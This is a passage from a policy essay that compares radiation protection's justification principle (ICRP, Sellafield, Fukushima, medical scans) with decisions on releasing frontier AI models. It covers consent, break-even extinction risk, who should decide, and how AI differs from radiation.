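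The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, treats this as a matter of consent. He objects that Bostrom adds up gains in life expectancy without asking whether people want the gamble, and suspects that most would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed in exchange for living to 1,000. He accepts that unanimous consent is impossible, but wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. It is fair to ask who agreed to the risk of a new chatbot on behalf of people who gain nothing from it, although a global vote on every release would be absurd.

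A risk can be harder to accept when it is expressed as expected deaths. At either break-even point, the invented release kills 2,400 people on average. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, used this kind of conversion to criticise the safety case for an American particle collider. Other physicists had considered it reassuring that the chance of destroying the Earth was below 1 in 50 million. Kent calculated that this allowed for up to 120 deaths on average, and argued that no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He added that if people are averse to risk, as is usually assumed, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing the expected number of people for certain.

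Kent then compared the collider with British radiation policy. The rules for nuclear waste disposal required a risk below 1 in a million per year for events that would typically kill a handful of people. Scaled to the world population, the same standard would require a yearly risk far below 1 in 10^15. The break-even point for extinction in the AI example is about 300 million times higher than that. Much of the gap arises because Kent's standard ignores benefits, and he concedes that criticism of this is partly fair. But he insists that a favourable balance can show only that a risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible.

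Adding up dollars also hides how much the acceptable risk depends on people's attitude to risk. In slides by Jones (2025), AI brings economic growth of 10% a year but has a one-off chance of killing everyone. Under one standard assumption about how people value extra income, a 33% risk is acceptable. If extra income matters less to people who are already well off, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less. It rises again to about 25% if AI also halves death rates, because rich people value longer life more than extra goods. ICRP's equation counts a dollar of V from entertainment the same as a dollar from medicine, but perhaps it shouldn't when the technology could kill everyone.

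Counting future generations makes the calculation even more extreme. Kent roughly estimates that destroying the Earth would prevent 10^17 future lives. At $10 million each, the invented release would break even at a probability of about 1 in 40 trillion, and no evidence about an AI model could establish a risk that low. Critics of such reasoning say it would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a large enough disaster. The philosopher Price (2023) answers in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer is good for the technology as a whole but weaker for a single release, whose added risk may be very small.

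Price also defends using rough probabilities, on the grounds that cost-benefit analysis often has to rely on contested expert judgements and that doing nothing is also a choice. Koessler and colleagues are more cautious. They warn that a fixed limit on risk gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and recommend that risk estimates inform decisions about AI but not determine them. The break-even probability is less exposed to this problem than an estimate of p, because a regulator can calculate it from the benefits and the value of a life before anyone has assessed the model. Evaluators would then have to say whether they can rule out a risk above 0.00024. Kent similarly wanted acceptable risks in physics to be agreed well in advance, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

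## What the cases share and how AI differs

In the radiation cases, whoever made the decision often had a stake in it, and the applicant usually supplied the evidence of benefit. The table compares these cases with frontier AI models.

| Case | Who applied | Who judged | Evidence of benefit | Alternatives | Time of decision | Anything refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe-fitting X-rays (US) | No one | State governments | Sales claims | Unclear | From 1957, after 37 years of use | Yes, in most states |
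| Smoke detector (US) | Manufacturers | Federal regulator | Estimate of lives saved | Photoelectric detectors | Full study ten years after licence-free sales began | No |
| Airport X-ray scanner (Europe) | Licence applicants | European Commission and national regulators | Assertion | Millimetre-wave scanners | 2011, two years after a bombing attempt | Yes |
| CT scan of one patient | Referring doctor | Radiologist | Reason on the referral form | Required in the EU, often missed | Before the scan, in principle | Unknown |
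| THORP | BNFL | Ministers | Contracts and economic case | Dry storage, dismissed | After construction | No |
| MOX plant | BNFL | Ministers | Consultants' forecast, partly secret | Only cancellation | Five years after construction | No |
| Rolls-Royce reactor | Trade association | Environment secretary | Description without a price | Compared but not ranked | Before the design was complete | No |
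| US reactors | Licence applicants | Congress, in 1954 | Assumed from the law | In environmental reviews | Decades before most reactors | No separate test |
| Fukushima relocation | No one | National government | Assumed from the dose | No evidence of any | Six weeks after the accident | No |
| Frontier AI models | No one | The developer | Broad claims, if any | Rivals' models, mainly when assessing risk | Around release or later | One model, because of its risks |

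Authorities refused only two of the radiation uses outright: X-raying feet in shoe shops and X-raying passengers at European airports. No nuclear plant failed the justification test. Both of the refused uses had a ready substitute that used no ionising radiation. ICRP's test doesn't require anyone to consider substitutes, but these substitutes probably did more than any calculation of net benefit to make refusal possible.

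A series of approvals doesn't prove the test is weak. The smoke detector was rightly approved, and some companies may have dropped poor proposals because they expected a refusal. But the MOX plant would have failed the test if its forecast had been accurate, a quarter of the scans in the European audit were not rated appropriate, and the long relocation after Fukushima probably did most of the people who moved more harm than good.

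### Why weak cases get through

The people who want an activity usually estimate its benefit, and they have reason to overestimate it. In its original plan for the MOX plant, BNFL promised a gain of £400 million. Sumner and Gilmour (1995) argued in *Radiation Protection and Moral Theory* that cost-benefit analysis can hide the aims of interested parties behind an appearance of objectivity. In one of their examples, the British transport department proposed a value for a human life at the very bottom of the range that studies suggested, because it did not want to move too far from its previous figure.

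Biased promoters can't be the whole explanation, though. Ministers took their MOX forecast from outside consultants, who were wrong by hundreds of millions of pounds, and no company was promoting the relocation in Fukushima.

Late decisions better explain the two Sellafield cases. BNFL had built both plants before ministers considered whether they were justified, so refusing could no longer save the cost of construction. But an early decision rests on less evidence, and ministers approved the Rolls-Royce reactor without knowing its price. Andy Mayall, who led a session at an ICRP workshop in 2023, raised further problems of timing. Some activities bring their benefits soon and most of their harm later, and in some cases waste management was an afterthought. Important new knowledge may also appear after an authority has approved a practice. A single decision is poorly suited to these problems,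 whether it is made early or late.

Approving a broad category can allow bad uses along with good ones. The NRC treats a 1954 decision by Congress as covering every reactor since. But narrow categories haven't reliably produced better decisions. Doctors justify CT scans one patient at a time and still get many of them wrong. Britain assessed reactor designs separately, but in Fingleton's view the assessments were often boilerplate. A category is too broad only if the uses inside it differ enough to need different answers. Light water reactors probably don't differ that much, but tutoring and detailed virology advice from the same AI model do.

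Authorities also rely on others to catch mistakes later, as British ministers did when they approved the Rolls-Royce reactor. This is reasonable for routine doses, because regulators measure discharges and can enforce a limit. It is much less reasonable when the later safeguard doesn't exist yet, as with Britain's waste repository, or when it addresses a different question. A safety licence, for example, doesn't resolve doubts about price.

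In the failures, the people who could refuse knew a good deal about radiation but much less about whatever decided whether the benefit outweighed the harm. British ministers had an estimate of the MOX plant's dose in thousandths of a microsievert, but no reliable idea of how much fuel it would make. Radiologists know roughly what dose a scan gives, but may not know why the patient needs it. Japanese officials could measure contamination, but had no estimate of how many people would die from being moved.

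### What the principle should demand

Specialists have also paid justification less attention than the other principles. When Sumner and Gilmour searched a database of radiation literature, they found 5 references to justification and 91 to ALARA.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who came to the subject as an outsider, describes in *Why we need more than justification in the ethics of radiological protection* a "strange mismatch" between what ICRP's principles seem to require and how people have interpreted them. He distinguishes three readings of justification. It might require the maximum benefit, so that a practice is justified only if no alternative would do more good. It might require only a positive net benefit, which is ICRP's position. Or a positive net benefit might create only a presumption in favour of the practice, which other values can override.

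In the invented example near the start, an authority that required the maximum benefit would reject the radiation practice because a radiation-free method does more good, while one that required only a positive net benefit would accept it. If a positive net benefit created only a presumption in favor of the practice, the authority would normally accept it, but might refuse if all 100,000 exposed people lived in one poor district and the benefit went elsewhere.

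Taken literally, maximum benefit is too demanding, because nobody can list every alternative use of the money. The presumption comes closest to how governments behave. For example, the United States removed its backscatter scanners because of privacy, which has nothing to do with dose. The presumption's weakness is that an official can nearly always find a value that supports the decision they already prefer, so an authority would need to name the values that count before seeing the application.

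An ICRP workshop on ethics described justification as a gatekeeper that can reject activities that do more harm than good but cannot choose among alternatives. ICRP defends this low bar on grounds of competence, saying that the judgement "goes far beyond the scope of radiological protection".

That is a good reason for radiation experts not to make the whole comparison alone, but someone should still make it, and nobody did for the Rolls-Royce reactor.

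Gardiner would require more than a positive balance of benefits over harms. He proposes that the exposure should also be necessary, that the people exposed should receive a proportional benefit, and that the justification should be public. His chapter *The need for a public “explosion” in the ethics of radiological protection* (2015) discusses nuclear power in particular.

A necessity requirement would have stopped both the shoe-fitting machine and the backscatter scanner. The smoke detector is a harder case because a photoelectric model also detects fires, so a strict official might call americium unnecessary even if the substitute saved fewer lives. "Necessary" therefore has to mean necessary to achieve the same quality of result.

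Proportional benefit matters most when the harm crosses a border. Sumner and Gilmour give the example of krypton-85, a radioactive gas that Sellafield releases and that spreads around the world. A 1992 draft permit put the collective dose from one year's releases at 123 person-sieverts, shared among 4.5 billion people. At the risk estimate then in use, that would mean about six fatal cancers, almost all outside Britain, among people who gained nothing from the plant.

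ICRP advises against counting deaths in this way, because each person receives only 27 billionths of a sievert. Sumner and Gilmour reply with the case of a gunman who has vowed to kill one Londoner at random. The risk to each Londoner is tiny, but the police should still stop him. The comparison is a little unfair, because the gunman intends to kill and offers nothing in return. Sumner and Gilmour also conclude that the only acceptable discharge is zero unless one accepts some form of utilitarianism. A limit of zero would forbid almost any industry that spreads a small risk.

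Gardiner's proposal is more workable. If each case is valued at $5 million, the risk to each person from a year's krypton emissions is worth less than one cent, so a very small benefit would be proportionate. Nobody has a way to pay such a small sum to everyone on Earth, but the total is about $30 million a year, which a regulator could at least compare with the cost of capturing the gas.

The MOX plant would have failed a publicity requirement, because the published reports left out the prices and sales volumes on which the case for it depended. Publicity allows someone who knows the market to point out an error in a forecast before the government relies on it, although it doesn't make the forecast correct.

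### Who should take part

In *Ethical considerations on stakeholder engagement in radiological risk governance*, Gaston Meskens (2020) is more concerned with who makes the judgement than with how large the benefit must be. He argues that people have a right to take part in decisions about practices that might harm them, and in producing the knowledge behind those decisions, which makes them the primary stakeholders. Scientists, regulators and companies already have authority that the people at risk usually lack. They deserve a hearing too, but mainly because they improve the decision.

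By this standard, the British consultation on the Rolls-Royce reactor fell well short, because Defra never asked the public whether the benefits outweighed the harm. Residents near Fukushima who carried their own dosimeters were closer to what Meskens has in mind, because they helped produce the evidence and could use it to decide whether to go home.

Participation can also give officials information they lack. For example, a nurse in a care home can tell them which residents would not survive a bus journey, which dose maps do not show.

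Meskens acknowledges the practical difficulties. Who is affected may depend on geography, as with a power plant, or on age and sex, as with a medical test. Future generations can't take part, and some people who could don't want to. Those at risk may also disagree with one another, and since a right to take part doesn't give each person a veto, someone still has to decide how to resolve the disagreement.

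### ICRP's revision

ICRP is reviewing its advice on justification through Task Group 124, which it approved in April 2022 and which began work that October. In *Principle of Justification* (2023), the group's chair, Nobuhiko Ban, cites Fukushima, where protective actions kept doses low but the health of elderly people got worse after they moved. Ban concludes that decisions should take account of people's lives in the affected area, not just their exposure.

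ICRP has given the group seven questions:

- How can justification take account of wellbeing as a whole?
- How should it treat the social effects of an activity that may not expose anyone?
- How should benefits be valued and compared with harm from radiation, including harm that may never happen?
- How should individual rights be balanced against the common good?
- What is the protection of other species and ecosystems worth?
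- Who should take part, and who is responsible for the final decision?
- How can the three principles of protection stay consistent with one another?

The questions of how to value benefits and who decides caused the most trouble in the cases above, and ICRP still has to ask them more than 40 years after it introduced the principle. The review is also in some tension with ICRP's defence of the low bar, because if the wider balance is beyond radiation experts, they need help from others before they can advise on wellbeing and ecosystems. The group has partly recognised this by planning workshops with experts from other fields.

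The review also covers emergencies. *Emergency Exposure Situation* (Callen-Kovtunova, 2023) suggests several decisions that might need analysis, including whether to evacuate or shelter people on the basis of conditions inside a damaged plant. An authority would then act before anyone had measured a release, as Japan's did on the first night.

The group is studying whether medicine's three levels of justification could work elsewhere (ICRP, 2025). For nuclear power, the levels might be the technology, a type of reactor and an individual plant. The IAEA guide already divides airport screening similarly, into the principle, the airport and the passenger.

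More levels would help if each one covered something the others left out. In medicine, however, nobody revisits the decision at the top level, and at the bottom level the radiologist often relies on a form filled in by the doctor who wants the scan. Having three levels also makes it easier for each authority to assume that another has checked the benefit.

ICRP (2026) lists the group as still active at the end of 2025. ICRP requires a public consultation on every report in its journal, so a draft should appear well before the final version. The recent news items that ICRP had posted by mid-July 2026 do not mention one.

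### Where AI differs from radiation

ICRP wanted benefits weighed against risks even though nobody could yet do the calculation. It conceded in its first numbered publication, from the late 1950s, that "a proper balance between risks and benefits cannot yet be made" (quoted in Ban), because it lacked good figures for either the biological damage or the benefits. In *Ethics and radiation protection*, Sven Ove Hansson suggests that his fellow philosophers could learn from radiation specialists how to find pragmatic answers to problems that may be insoluble in principle. So if a difference between the cases makes benefits and risks harder to weigh for AI, that is not automatically a reason to skip the decision.

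AI has no unit like the sievert, which lets a regulator add a dose from X-rays to one from plutonium. Nobody can add a fraud, a stolen password and a small chance of a pandemic in the same way. But the sievert depends on more than physical measurement. Sumner and Gilmour point out that calculating a person's effective dose could involve more than forty parameters, including the length of life lost to each type of cancer, and they object to building moral judgements into a scientific unit. People constructed the sievert, and they could construct rough scales for AI. The lack of a unit weakens only the part of justification that relies on calculation. Regulators can refuse a radioactive brooch without calculating its dose, and they could refuse a pointless and dangerous AI model on similar grounds.

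A more serious difference is that AI has no known relation between exposure and harm. Radiation scientists have followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki for decades, whereas no one has observed an AI catastrophe. The contrast is smaller at low doses, where the linear model is an assumption. *Essentials of the system of radiological protection* (2025), ICRP's restatement of its system, describes its approach as "acknowledging uncertainty without ignoring potential harm". But data from higher doses allow ICRP to treat the linear model as an upper limit on the risk. No comparable data limit estimates of the probability of an AI disaster, which is why they can differ by a factor of a thousand.

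This mainly makes the calculation less reliable, but it also weakens the case for leaving the decision to experts. A radiation regulator knows more about the harm than most applicants do, whereas an AI regulator might know less than the company, at least at first. The regulator's independence would still be valuable when the company earns money from approval.

AI losses can also be total and shared by everyone. A severe reactor accident in Britain might cost tens of billions of pounds, but the rest of the country would survive to pay for it and change the rules. ICRP can treat every justification as provisional because people can correct a mistake, but nobody could correct one that killed everyone. There is also no equivalent of the dose limit, which protects the individual when a regulator wrongly approves a product, because nobody can cap one person's share of a risk that everybody faces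 equally. The decision to go ahead therefore has to provide the protection that radiation rules divide among three principles. This strengthens the case for requiring justification, but the calculation becomes almost useless, because the break-even probability of extinction in the invented release was 1 in 3.3 million, far below anything an evaluator could confirm.

When a risk crosses borders, one government has a weaker claim to decide whether it is justified. ICRP's first publication left the final decision to each country only "insofar as operations within one country do not affect other countries". The krypton from Sellafield fell under that exception, and so would an AI model capable of causing a global disaster. Because a national authority has no mandate from people abroad, this is a reason for international agreement. It is not a reason to leave the decision to developers, since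 a private company has no mandate from anyone.

X-rays, like AI models, can have many uses. The same kind of tube can find a lung tumour or help sell shoes, so authorities judged the uses instead of the technology. But a shoe shop had to buy a machine and put it where an inspector could see it, whereas a user can switch an AI model from homework to weapons by typing a different sentence. This weakens the case for a single verdict on a whole model and for trying to list its uses in advance. It also makes a formal test hard to defend for a model with little capacity to do serious harm, because many of its benefits will come from uses no applicant thought of. For dangerous uses that a company can recognise and restrict, the case for a formal test is as strong as it is for radiation.

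Both radioactive sources and AI can be deliberately misused. ICRP has a task group working on malicious acts as well as accidents, because people can steal radioactive sources. But most radiation doses come from physical processes that don't adapt to the shielding, whereas someone attacking an AI system looks for the weakest safeguard, tells others how to get round it and tries again when the company repairs it. A failure rate measured last month may be wrong today, which makes calculations based on it less reliable. This strengthens the case for a justification test, because British ministers could reasonably assume that a reactor would stay within its dose constraint, while an AI developer has much less reason to assume that a filter will hold.

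AI changes much faster than nuclear technology, and this difference does the most to weaken justification, at least as radiation protection practises it. A two-year inquiry may suit a reactor that should run for decades, but not a model that its maker replaces within a year. Approving a class of models in advance is quicker, but a class defined by this year's abilities may not fit next year's models, whereas light water reactors change slowly enough for one definition to cover them for a long time. Published weights are an exception because copies stay in use long after the company has moved on, and no one can recall them, so even a slow decision would be worth making before publication.
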